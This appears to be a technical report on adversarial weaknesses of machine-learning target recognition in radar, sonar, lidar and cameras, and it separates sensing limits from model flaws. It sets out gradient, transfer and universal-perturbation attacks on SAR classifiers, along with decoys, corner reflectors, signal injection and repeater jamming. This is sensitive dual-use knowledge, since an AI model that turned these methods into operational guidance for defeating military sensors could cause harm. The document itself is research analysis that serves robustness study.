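# Adversarial vulnerabilities of machine-learning target recognition in radar and other sensors

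## How a sensor recognises a target

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software uses sensor data to assign an object a class label, such as "tank" or "truck". The sensor may be a radar, a camera, a sonar or a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Armed forces want ATR because it reduces a pilot's workload and makes strikes more precise, and related methods help robots to recognise landmarks. Most current systems use neural networks, programs that learn from examples how to assign the labels.

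An adversary can deceive such a system in two ways. One is to exploit something a particular model happened to learn, which a better model might not. The other is to control what the sensor receives, so that the measurement no longer contains the information that separates a tank from a truck and no software could recover the right answer. A defender can retrain a faulty model but needs a different or additional sensor when the measurement fails. Both kinds of deception act somewhere between the radar's pulse and the label the model assigns.

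### From pulse to image

A radar transmits a pulse of radio energy. The ground and the objects on it reflect a small part of that energy back to the antenna as an echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that arrives after a time *t* comes from a distance of *ct*/2, because the pulse travels out and back in that time.

To recognise a vehicle, the radar must also separate the echoes of its parts. How finely it can do so along the line of sight depends on its bandwidth, *B*, the span of frequencies that the pulse covers. Take two reflecting points, one a distance *d* behind the other. The echo from the farther point travels 2*d* more and arrives 2*d*/*c* later. A receiver can compress the pulse into a spike about 1/*B* seconds long, and the two spikes stay separate only if the delay is at least that long. Setting 2*d*/*c* equal to 1/*B* gives the range resolution:

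*d* = *c* / (2*B*)

A bandwidth of 500 MHz gives a range resolution of 0.3 m. The radar behind MSTAR, the best-known recognition dataset, had a bandwidth of 591 MHz and a resolution of 0.3047 m, according to *Graph-based Active Learning for Semi-supervised Classification of SAR Data* (2022). Based on bandwidth alone, its resolution would be 0.25 m. A difference of this size is not unusual, because the processing that suppresses false peaks around strong reflectors also widens every point in the image.

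The strength of an echo depends on the object's radar cross section, which is its apparent size to the radar, measured in square metres and determined by how much energy it sends back. Physical size is a poor guide to cross section. A large metal sphere with a silhouette of 1 m² has a cross section of about 1 m² from every direction. A flat metal plate of area *A*, facing the radar squarely, has a cross section of 4π*A*²/λ², where λ is the wavelength. At 9.6 GHz, the frequency of the MSTAR radar, the wavelength is 3.1 cm and a square plate of 1 m² has a cross section of about 13,000 m². If the plate turns by one degree, nearly all of this reflection misses the radar. Echo strength also depends on distance, and an object twice as far away returns one-sixteenth of the power.

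A vehicle has plates, edges and corners, so its echo changes with the aspect angle, the direction from which the sensor views it. This direction is given by the azimuth, measured around the vehicle, and the depression angle, measured down from the horizontal at the radar.

Measuring range gives only a line of echoes, ordered by distance. Separating points that lie side by side requires a narrow beam, but at 9.6 GHz the beam from a one-metre antenna is about 300 m wide at a distance of 10 km. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) overcomes this by moving the antenna. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system collects echoes from successive positions and combines them in phase to form an image. For finer detail, the radar has to view the scene over a wider range of angles during the flight. Resolving 0.3 m at 9.6 GHz takes about three degrees.

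Each pixel of the resulting image records the returning wave's strength and its phase, which is the wave's position within its cycle. Users can discard the phase and keep a greyscale image of the strengths, as *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) notes. Even uniform ground looks grainy in this image, because many small reflectors, such as stones or blades of grass, share each pixel, and their waves randomly reinforce or cancel one another. Engineers call this grain speckle. Averaging several independent measurements smooths it but usually loses some detail.

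A tall object casts a radar shadow, a dark patch of ground behind it that the pulse cannot reach. On level ground, the shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, so a vehicle 2.5 m high casts a shadow of about 9 m at 15° and 2.5 m at 45°. The shadow's outline carries information about the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Heiligers and Huizing in which shadows alone gave 77.0% accuracy on MSTAR.

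### Other signals and other sensors

Recognition software can also work on a range profile, which is the strength of a target's radar echo at each distance along the line of sight. A vehicle seven metres long, viewed end on at 0.3 m resolution, fills about 23 cells of the profile. The radar can produce a profile without a long flight path, but everything at the same distance falls into the same cell, and a small turn of the vehicle rearranges the peaks. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed a recogniser for such profiles. Combining several looks at a target improved the recogniser's performance, according to an abstract from SPIE, the optics and photonics society.

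A third radar input is the Doppler signature. Motion towards the radar at speed *v* raises the frequency of the echo by 2*v*/λ, or 640 Hz at 10 m/s for a 9.6 GHz radar. Moving parts add their own shifts. The upper run of a tank's track moves forwards at twice the speed of the hull, while a truck's wheels and a helicopter's blades produce other patterns. Radar operators once identified targets by listening to these signals.

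Cameras record reflected light, so they depend on illumination. They capture fine detail across the view but do not measure distance directly. Infrared cameras record heat. Dudgeon and Lacoss (1993), in the *Lincoln Laboratory Journal*, point out that a tank can be hotter or colder than its background, so the same vehicle may appear bright in one image and dark in another. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to build a three-dimensional set of points. In a comparison of four sensor types, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) lists only 3D lidar as independent of the target's pose and only the visual camera as sensitive to illumination. Sonar works like radar but uses sound, the usual choice under water because radio waves fade there within a short distance. The same resolution formula applies, with the speed of sound in water, about 1,500 m/s, replacing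 *c*.

### From image to label

A radar image may cover square kilometres and contain only a handful of vehicles. Dudgeon and Lacoss describe how the work is usually divided. A simple detection step scans all the data and passes on small portions that might hold a target, then a more demanding recognition step rejects clutter (real objects that are not targets) and labels the rest. In the same issue of the *Lincoln Laboratory Journal*, Novak, Owirka and Netishen gave their detector a low threshold so that it would miss few targets. It let through many false alarms, which the later stages reduced by a factor of 100. Masarik and colleagues (2022) find that all automatic target recognition (ATR) algorithms still share the same basic structure: detect, characterise, classify, output. Characterising a target means estimating properties such as its orientation, which some classifiers need.

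Early classifiers often used template matching, which compares a new image with stored reference images of each vehicle from many directions and picks the vehicle with the closest correlation. Developers often build a template by averaging several images taken over a span of angles. According to another SPIE abstract, averaging too many images in a test on MSTAR data blurred the strongest reflecting points, while averaging too few left poor edges.

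A more basic limit, identified by Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, is that matching against measured examples works only for situations in the reference library. The MSTAR programme therefore pursued a model-based method. Diemunsch and Wissinger describe how its software generated a hypothesis about the target, predicted the radar signature from a stored model of the vehicle, and compared the prediction with the image.

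A neural network replaces explicit comparison with a learned calculation. It passes the pixel values through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to produce one score for each class. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the correct class usually gets the highest score. Lincoln Laboratory had applied neural networks to SAR images by 1993, but Lemeire and colleagues place the general shift to such networks in the past decade. They report that deep networks, which have many layers, significantly outperform the older approaches.

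The limit that Keydel and colleagues described also applies to these networks, because their weights reflect the conditions of the training images. Simulation can cheaply widen the range of conditions. Sandia National Laboratories presents an on-board system that identifies 34 military ground vehicles and was trained only on synthetic radar data, generated from computer models of the vehicles. But simulated images differ from measured ones in clutter, scattering and speckle, so a network that performs well in simulation may still fail in the field.

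### MSTAR and the datasets that followed

Most published research on SAR recognition uses measured data from one source, the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) dataset. It came from a 1990s programme that AFRL ran with the US defence research agency DARPA. An airborne X-band radar (around 10 GHz) imaged ten kinds of military vehicle: four armoured personnel carriers, two tanks, a self-propelled gun, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. The images cover all azimuths at intervals of about one degree. AFRL's *Available Data* page still lists the dataset.

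In the standard MSTAR test, developers train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on 3,203 taken at 15°. Shaya reports 99.1% accuracy with a modern network, or about 29 mistakes, and published results have stood near 99% for several years. The test is easy because the viewing angle changes by only two degrees and the vehicle sits in the centre of every picture. The training and test images also show the same ground, so part of the score can come from the background. Good results on MSTAR show that a network can separate these vehicles within this collection, but they are little evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

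*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset meant to replace it. The dataset covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, which a drone imaged in two frequency bands, in four polarisations (orientations of the transmitted and received waves) and at four depression angles. The bandwidth of 1,200 MHz gives a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 m. The stated total is 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this includes each picture twice, in two coordinate systems. The paper's tables support this, listing 97,375 images in one system and 96,949 in the other.

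Along with the new data, researchers developed models that first learn from unlabelled SAR images. *SARATR-X* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the same name, pretrained on about 180,000 unlabelled target images from 14 datasets. During pretraining, the network is given images with parts hidden and learns to predict features of the missing parts. Developers can then adapt it to a particular task with fewer labelled examples. Liu and colleagues tested it against nine other classifiers, including ConvNeXt, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

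| Difference between training and test images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (15° to 30°, 45° and 60°) | 43.1% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Azimuth (one sixth of the circle to the rest) | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Scene (open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

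Current networks cope fairly well with a change of band or polarisation but badly with a change of angle or scene. Guessing among 40 types would give 2.5%, so the low figures are better than chance, but they are too low for practical use. Shaya confirmed the effect of angle while holding the amount of training data fixed. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. In Shaya's test of new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% and ConvNeXt 22.8%, the reverse of their order in the table. The ranking seems to depend on how each team trained the networks, and pretraining on SAR images did not solve the problem in either study.

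These results also affect how to interpret attack experiments. Classifiers are almost always right on MSTAR when nobody interferes, so an attack there causes nearly all the errors observed under it. But in an unfamiliar scene, the best of the ten classifiers is wrong two times out of three even without an attack.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An attacker may want to hide a target, change its label, or create a false target. Hiding succeeds if the detection step misses the vehicle or the recognition step classifies it as clutter. A label change is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. A false target has to pass both steps. MSTAR images are already cropped around a single vehicle, so an experiment that uses only these images can test label changes but not whether a detector would miss the vehicle in a full scene.

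Access describes what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how each change to the input would move the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the internals and either observes the model's answers or builds the attack against a substitute model. The second method relies on transfer, which means that an attack built against one model also works on another. Knowledge of the sensor is separate from access. Lemeire and colleagues criticise earlier attacks on SAR for assuming that the attacker knows the aspect angle in advance, since an attacker on the ground may well not know it.

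The point of entry is the place in the chain where the attacker intervenes. An attack on the scene changes the target or its surroundings, for instance with camouflage or with corner reflectors, which are metal shapes that return radar energy strongly towards its source. An attack on the signal adds energy to it on its way to the receiver, as a jammer does. An attack on the hardware exploits a defect in the components or circuits of some sensors to alter their output. An attack on the data changes the recorded measurement before the model receives it, and an attack on training corrupts the examples or labels the model learns from.

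An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a trained model give a wrong output. Researchers call an attack physical if it alters the scene or the signal before the sensor records it, and digital if it alters the data afterwards. Studies usually measure an attack's success by its fooling rate, the share of inputs on which it causes a wrong output. Some count only the images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, which makes rates hard to compare across studies.

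People find SAR images hard to interpret, as Lemeire and colleagues observe, so a user is likely to rely on the software, and an attacker has less need than with photographs to make an alteration look natural. Physical attacks are more worrying in the field than digital ones because they require access only to the scene or the signal, not to the victim's data. However, Lemeire and colleagues found no validated demonstration of a physical adversarial attack on a SAR recognition network against a radar in flight, and every evaluation of such a "physical" attack that they reviewed took place in simulation.

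## Weaknesses of the model and weaknesses of sensing, defined

Knowing where an attacker intervenes is not enough to tell whether better software would help. A reflector beside a tank may exploit a flaw specific to one network, or it may mask the tank's echo so completely that no program could find the tank. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing a model's error under attack with the lowest error any program could achieve on the same data.

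### The lowest error any program can reach

A sensor turns a scene into a measurement:

*x* = *O*(*s*) + *n*

Here *s* is the scene, including anything the attacker has put in it, and *n* is noise. *O* is the forward model, which describes mathematically how a scene becomes a measurement. For a SAR image, it covers the flight path, the bandwidth and the way the echoes combine. The software computes a label, *f*(*x*), which depends on the scene only through *x*. Two scenes that produce the same *x* therefore get the same label, whatever *f* is.

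Suppose that tanks and trucks are equally likely. Each class produces a range of measurements, because the noise varies and the vehicles stand at different angles on different ground. Let *P*(*A*) be the probability that a tank's measurement falls in some set *A*, and *R*(*A*) the same probability for a truck. A decision rule amounts to picking a set *A* and calling everything in it a tank. The rule is wrong about trucks inside *A* and tanks outside it, so its error is

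½[*R*(*A*) + 1 − *P*(*A*)] = ½[1 − (*P*(*A*) − *R*(*A*))]

The best rule makes *P*(*A*) − *R*(*A*) as large as possible. The largest value this difference can take is the total variation distance between the two distributions, or TV, which gives

lowest error = (1 − TV) / 2

If TV is 1, the classes never produce the same measurement, and there is a rule that is always right. If TV is 0, their measurements have identical distributions, and every rule is wrong half the time. Sharpening or enlarging the image cannot reduce the lowest achievable error rate, because the result is still calculated from *x*.

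The irreducible error is the lowest error any rule can reach under attack. The usual definition assumes that the defender first fixes a rule and that the attacker, who knows it, then makes the most damaging change to the measurements from a permitted set. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, call this error the optimal adversarial risk. A particular model's excess error is its error under attack minus the irreducible error.

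In this report, "sensing weakness" means the irreducible part and "model weakness" means the excess. Neither is a standard term in the literature.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the measurement is a single number that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), centred on +2 for tanks and −2 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Without an attacker, the best rule calls every positive reading a tank. It mislabels a tank only when noise pulls the reading more than two standard deviations below the centre, which happens 2.3% of the time. It mislabels trucks at the same rate, when noise pushes the reading more than two standard deviations above their centre.

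If the attacker can shift each reading by up to *e*, pushing tank readings down and truck readings up moves the two centres to 2 − *e* and −(2 − *e*), so the curves overlap more. Pydi and Jog proved that for normal distributions of this kind, no rule beats the zero threshold as long as *e* is less than 2. Once *e* reaches 2, a defender can do no better than ignore the reading and always give the same answer.

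| Largest shift *e* | Irreducible error | Error of the zero threshold | Excess error of the zero threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 points |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 points |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0 points |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 3 | 50% | 84.1% | 34 points |

The last row shows that a model can have excess error even when the measurement has become useless. At *e* = 3, the zero threshold does worse than random guessing because the attacker can push most tanks and most trucks to the wrong side of it.

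Suppose that a different model is wrong 70% of the time at *e* = 1. Its excess error is 54 percentage points, and no retraining could remove the remaining 16. A tiny flaw can cause an error rate this high. For example, the model could use the zero threshold but answer "truck" for readings between 1.52 and 1.53, and "tank" in the mirror-image strip on the negative side. Readings seldom land in these strips by chance, so the error without an attacker rises only from 2.3% to 2.6%. But the attacker can push any tank reading between 0.52 and 2.53 into the positive strip, and any tank reading below 1 past zero. Together these make up 70% of tank readings.

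The strips would barely affect the score on an ordinary accuracy test. A neural network's input has thousands of dimensions rather than one, which leaves far more room for such flaws. Networks develop them partly because they rely on features that predict the label but are easy to alter.

### Measurements that an attacker can merge

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, trace the irreducible error under attack to pairs of measurements that are "adversarially indistinguishable". A tank measurement and a truck measurement form such a pair if the attacker can change both into the same third measurement, in which case any rule gets at most one of them right.

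In a simple example, a classifier must sort ten tank images and ten truck images, all equally likely. The attacker can make some tank images identical to some truck images, and at most four such pairs can be formed without using an image twice. Any rule must get at least one image in each pair wrong, so it makes at least four mistakes in 20. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the largest possible set of pairs gives the exact minimum error when the defender may use any rule, so the irreducible error here is 20%.

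An attacker who can move each measurement by up to *e* can make two measurements identical if they are at most 2*e* apart. Pydi and Jog write the irreducible error as (1 − *D*)/2, where *D* is the smallest share of each class left unpaired when measurements within that distance are paired across the two classes. With *e* = 0, only identical measurements can pair, so *D* equals TV and the formula is the same as the one without an attacker.

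The size of a change does not show which weakness it exploits. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, each averaging +0.2 for tanks and −0.2 for trucks, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Together the pixels separate the classes as well as the single reading did, so the lowest possible error is again 2.3%. By a formula of Bhagoji and colleagues for normal distributions, an attacker who can shift every pixel by 0.1 raises that error to 15.9%, and a shift of 0.2, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, raises it to 50%. If all the evidence were in one pixel averaging ±2, the same shift of 0.2 would raise the error only to 3.6%. A change too faint to notice can therefore destroy the information in an image if that information is spread thinly across many pixels.

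Removing excess error may also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. Suppose one pixel averages ±1.2 and 64 others each average ±0.2. Without an attacker, the best rule uses all 65 pixels and errs 2.3% of the time, but its error rises to 27.4% when an attacker can shift each pixel by 0.2. A rule that uses only the strong pixel errs 15.9% of the time under that attack, which is the irreducible error. Without an attack, it errs 11.5% of the time, five times as often as the 65-pixel rule. A defender who expects few attacks could reasonably keep the 65-pixel rule.

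Trained networks show excess error. Bhagoji and colleagues trained networks to withstand attack, using two classes at a time from sets of handwritten digits, clothing pictures and photographs. The networks still made more errors than the calculated minimum, and the gap grew as the permitted change to the input grew.

### Scenes that produce the same measurement

Even without an attacker, a forward model may map different scenes to the same measurement. A range profile adds up the reflections from everything at the same distance. If the waves arrive in step, two reflectors of strengths 3 and 1 in one cell give the same total as two reflectors of strength 2. If a tank and a truck differed only in this way, TV would be 0 even with a noiseless receiver.

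The kernel, or null space, of a linear forward model is the set of scene changes that leave the measurement unchanged. Changes close to the kernel are nearly as hard to detect. If the forward model shrinks the difference between two vehicles to a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the lowest possible error rate is 48%. Many changes in the kernel do not harm recognition, however. For example, a radar can identify a tank without registering the colour of its paint.

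In *The Troublesome Kernel* (2025), Gottschling, Antun and colleagues traced two faults in programs that reconstruct images from measurements to the kernel: hallucinations, which are false but realistic details, and large errors caused by small changes in the data. Both can also occur when the forward model is ill-conditioned, meaning that it produces nearly the same measurements for different scenes. A method that reconstructs one image too well can wrongly add its details to another, and standard training may encourage this. For example, a network that sharpens radar images could add a gun barrel to a vehicle because most similar vehicles in its training set had one. The sharper image might make a classifier more confident without providing any more evidence about the vehicle.

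An attacker can exploit the kernel without access to the data or the model by arranging a scene that differs from a real tank only in ways the sensor does not register. The deception works against every sensor with the same forward model, whatever software it runs. Viewing the scene from another angle or in another frequency band changes the forward model and may expose the difference.

### Defects in the hardware

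An outsider can also alter a sensor's output without changing the quantity it measures. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, call this out-of-band signal injection. A microphone for speech may pick up ultrasound, a camera for visible light may respond to infrared, and the wires inside a device may act as an antenna. Holding a flame to a temperature sensor does not count, because the sensor is hot and its reading is correct.

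Fu and Xu had earlier proposed the name "transduction attacks" for attacks that "exploit a vulnerability in the physics of a sensor". Giechaskiel and Rasmussen preferred their own term because "transduction attacks" does not make clear that an attacker may target the wiring between the sensor and the rest of the system. In either case, the attacker exploits a hardware weakness.

Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019), in *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*, model the output as a combination of the true sensor signal, the noise and the attacker's signal. Added to the equation above, the attacker's signal gives roughly

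*x* = *O*(*s*) + *n* + *h*(*v*)

where *v* is the signal the attacker transmits and *h* describes what the circuit does to it. Giechaskiel and colleagues grade attacks by the control they give. In an existential injection the attacker can only disturb the readings, in a selective injection the attacker can insert a particular chosen signal, and in a universal injection any signal at all. Disturbance alone could hide a tank, but inserting a convincing false one would take much finer control.

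The injected term can raise the affected sensor's irreducible error to 50%, as a shift of 2 did in the worked example. But *h* is a property of a circuit, not of the physics of radar or light, so the defender can reduce it with shielding, a filter or a better component, without changing the model or the kind of sensor. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted that researchers had publicly demonstrated such attacks only in laboratories.

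Their survey leaves out jamming, and relay attacks on radar, lidar and sonar, because these do not depend on a hardware flaw. In repeater jamming, an attacker records a radar's pulse and sends back altered or delayed copies to create false echoes. These enter through the antenna at the frequency the radar must receive, so even a flawless receiver would record them. An error that the false echoes make unavoidable is a sensing weakness.

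### Three test cases

Suppose that an inflatable decoy gives exactly the same distribution of radar images as a real tank, so TV is 0, and that decoys and tanks are equally common. A model that labels them all "tank" is wrong half the time but has no excess error, so retraining it would not help. An infrared camera might show that the decoy has no warm engine. If the decoy instead matches only the total strength of the tank's echo, and the radar can resolve the positions of individual reflecting points, the two distributions differ. A model that labels this decoy "tank" may be failing to use information in the images, which is a model weakness.

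Corner reflectors added to a real tank create bright points in the radar image but leave the tank's own echo in place. Whether the resulting errors reflect a weakness of the model or of sensing depends on whether a truck, perhaps with reflectors of its own, could produce the same image. If no truck could, every mistake in telling the altered tank from a truck is excess error. If the reflectors swamp most of the tank's echo, altered tanks and altered trucks may become hard to separate, and part of the error is irreducible. An experiment that reports only that a network misclassified 80% of altered tanks does not distinguish between these two kinds of error. If there are only a few reflectors and most of the vehicle's signature remains visible, a model weakness is more likely, though counting the unchanged pixels would not prove it.

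Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, reversed the usual attack by altering images so that people would label them differently while the model's label stayed the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but models that had become too insensitive to change still classified it as a 3.

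They also attacked a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images that an automated procedure had altered within this limit, and on 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee still held, but it applied to the original label, which people no longer considered correct.

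The amount of irreducible error depends on whether error is measured against the label of the original input or the label of the altered one, a distinction Pydi and Jog draw. If the original label is used, some error is unavoidable when an attacker can turn an image of a 3 into a 5. If the new label is used and the altered image determines it, a perfect classification rule exists, so all the error is excess.

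In target recognition, the object on the ground determines the correct label. A tank under reflectors is still a tank, even if its image looks exactly like a truck's. If someone replaces the tank with a decoy, the correct label changes. A network trained to ignore every change up to a certain size might also ignore the difference between the tank and the decoy. To the extent that the measurements still distinguish them, this would be a weakness of the model. Tramèr and colleagues found that models hardened against small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that alter the true class.

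### What the irreducible error depends on

One objection to these definitions is that the irreducible error depends on which attacks count as possible. In the worked example, it rose from 2.3% to 50% as the permitted shift grew from 0 to 2. Someone who chose the limit after testing could therefore blame almost any failure on the sensor. Testers can avoid this by fixing the permitted attacks in advance, based on what an adversary could physically do, and reporting them with every result.

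The formulas also describe an attacker who sees each measurement, including its noise, before changing it. Someone who places reflectors around a tank has to do so before the radar passes, and may not know the aspect angle. A limit calculated for the better-informed attacker may therefore be too high for this one, which would make part of a model's excess error look irreducible. The worked example doesn't have this problem because the most damaging attack in it is a constant shift, which the attacker can choose without seeing the measurement.

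The average error also depends on how common each class is. If nine out of ten objects are real tanks and the decoys match them perfectly, a rule that labels every object a tank is wrong only 10% of the time, even though it accepts every decoy. Average error is a poor measure when one class is rare, so it is better to treat the classes as equally likely or to report the error for each class separately.

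No one knows the true distributions of the measurements either, so an estimate of the irreducible error depends on assumptions about images that nobody has collected. For two classes of small colour photographs, Pydi and Jog found an irreducible error of 0 at one attack strength when they used only the images themselves, but at least 25% at the same strength when they treated each image as the centre of a wide bell curve.

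Sensing weakness is always relative to a particular set of sensors and readings. In the worked example with *e* = 1, combining two independent readings would lower the irreducible error from 15.9% to 7.9%, and combining four would lower it to 2.3%. With *e* = 2, the error would stay at 50% however many readings the radar took, because the attacker can make both classes look the same in every reading. Adding a second sensor with the same accuracy, beyond the attacker's reach, would bring the error back down to 2.3%.

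Processing can also lose information, for example when a system discards the phase of a SAR image. An error that is irreducible given only the remaining greyscale image may be avoidable with the full data. In that case, the defender needs to change the processing but not the radar.

The formulas above cover two classes, whereas MSTAR has ten and ATRNet-STAR has 40. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends them to several classes and to measures of loss other than the error rate. With more than two classes, the irreducible error can exceed 50%. If ten equally likely vehicles all produced the same measurements, every rule would be wrong 90% of the time.

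A better rule may exist even if no one can find it. When Bhagoji and colleagues allowed large enough adversarial changes to the inputs, their training procedure no longer converged on a usable network. In image reconstruction, *The Troublesome Kernel* reports that it may be impossible to construct the optimal method for certain problems. Excess error is therefore an upper limit on what better software could gain from the same data, and retraining may recover only part of it.

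## Small changes to the data that fool a trained classifier

To exploit a flaw like the narrow strips in the worked example, an attacker first has to find it. An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, using the same mathematics used to train the network. Trying random changes to thousands of pixels would rarely succeed.

### Following the gradient

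Training relies on a loss, *L*, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low score. The training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed, does the same calculation for the pixels, and adjusts them to increase the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). It takes a single step:

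*x*′ = *x* + *e* · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *y* is the correct label and *e* is again the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. The gradient ∇*L* gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function reduces each rate to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full *e* in the direction that raises the loss.

A gradient is accurate only close to the image where the attacker calculated it, because a network's response curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, give the rule for updating the total change, δ:

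δᵢ₊₁ = Proj[δᵢ + *a* · sign(∇*L*(*x* + δᵢ, *y*))]

The attacker starts with δ = 0 and uses a step size *a* that is usually smaller than *e*. The projection, Proj, trims any change larger than *e* and keeps each pixel within the valid brightness range. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the desired wrong label.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel by 16/255, about 6% of the scale, moves the score by only 0.0006. If every pixel changes by that amount in the direction of its weight, the score moves by 10.3. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about 0.08. The aligned change is therefore 128 times as strong as random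 noise of the same size. This factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the image. Deep networks are more complex, but for small changes they behave enough like a weighted sum for this method to work.

The same kind of addition made the 100-pixel image in the earlier example unreadable by any rule, so a successful gradient attack does not by itself prove that the model is at fault.

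### Attacks with full knowledge of the model

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) were among the first to attack SAR classifiers in this way, in *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based SAR image target recognition*. Huang also led a study of attacks on range profiles that year. Later researchers tried more networks and more methods, mostly on MSTAR.

An attacker with full access to these networks can make them misclassify almost every image. *TAN* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested six networks that classified 96% to 99% of unaltered MSTAR images correctly. One attack repeats the sign method with momentum, so that each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. It cut accuracy to below 1% on five of the networks and to 8.3% on the sixth.

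*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports lower attack success rates for eight networks on MSTAR. On average, PGD fooled the networks on 73.0% of the images they had classified correctly, and the one-step method on 69.8%. The image quality after PGD corresponds to a typical change of about 7 grey levels out of 255. Repeated steps normally improve much more on a single step, so the search may have stopped well short of the most damaging change, which makes the 73% a poor guide to the worst an attacker could do.

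Zhang and colleagues' own attack moves pixels instead of changing their brightness. It lays a three-by-three grid of control points over the image, uses gradients to decide how far to shift each point, and smoothly warps the image to fit. The central point, over the vehicle, can move only a little, while the eight around it can move further. They set these limits because networks trained on MSTAR rely heavily on the background. The attack fooled the eight networks on 78.6% of images on average, compared with 74.1% for the best other method they tried.

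Zhang et al. and Lemeire et al. exclude images that the model misclassified before the attack from the fooling rate, whereas *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) counts them as fooled. On MSTAR, this changes the rate by at most a few percentage points. In the unfamiliar scenes of ATRNet-STAR, counting them would give even the best classifier a fooling rate of about 66% without an attack.

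### Attacks built on a substitute

An adversary will seldom have the weights of a military classifier, and usually has to develop an attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target. But an attack can overfit the substitute, just as a model can overfit its training data. In SAR images, for example, it can depend too much on the particular speckle pattern in the image. *Speckle-Variant Attack* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that repeatedly changes the speckle pattern while calculating the attack, so that the result depends less on any one pattern.

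Du and colleagues replaced the step-by-step search with a trained network. Their generator turns an image into an adversarial example in one pass, while a second network, the attenuator, learns to undo the changes. Training the two against each other favours changes that are hard to undo. The victims' accuracy, averaged over all 30 pairs of a substitute and a different victim, was 14% under this attack and 37% under the momentum method. The attack took about 2 milliseconds per image, a fifth of the time the momentum method took.

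The momentum method's results depended heavily on the choice of substitute. Attacks built on DenseNet121, a large network, left the other five networks with 10% to 29% accuracy, while attacks built on ShuffleNet, a small one, left them with 56% to 70%. Making a network give a specific wrong label chosen in advance was also harder. The generator's targeted attacks produced the desired label 98% of the time on the substitute but only 48% to 81% of the time on other networks.

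Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack for SAR Target Recognition*, assumed that the attacker had no access to the victim's weights, design or training images. The attacker trained a substitute on simulated radar images of bulldozers, cars, Humvees, tanks and trucks, and used it to calculate one universal perturbation, a fixed pattern to add to every image. A single pattern that changed pixels by at most 16 grey levels out of 255 fooled eight MSTAR networks on an average of 64.6% of images.

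They also compared such patterns with random noise. The table shows one comparison, between a pattern and uniform noise of the same strength.

| Network | Fooled by random noise | Fooled by the universal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 0% | 38.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.2% | 43.0% |
| ResNet50 | 2.6% | 67.0% |
| VGG11 | 6.4% | 51.2% |
| AlexNet | 24.5% | 68.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.4% | 75.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 62.9% | 79.6% |
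| ShuffleNetV2 | 72.9% | 76.6% |

For ResNet50, the pattern's structure causes nearly all the failures, as expected from the calculation above. ShuffleNetV2 fails almost as often under plain noise, so its high fooling rate mostly reflects a general fragility that an attacker could exploit without gradients. AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR images, was the most robust to both the pattern and plain noise.

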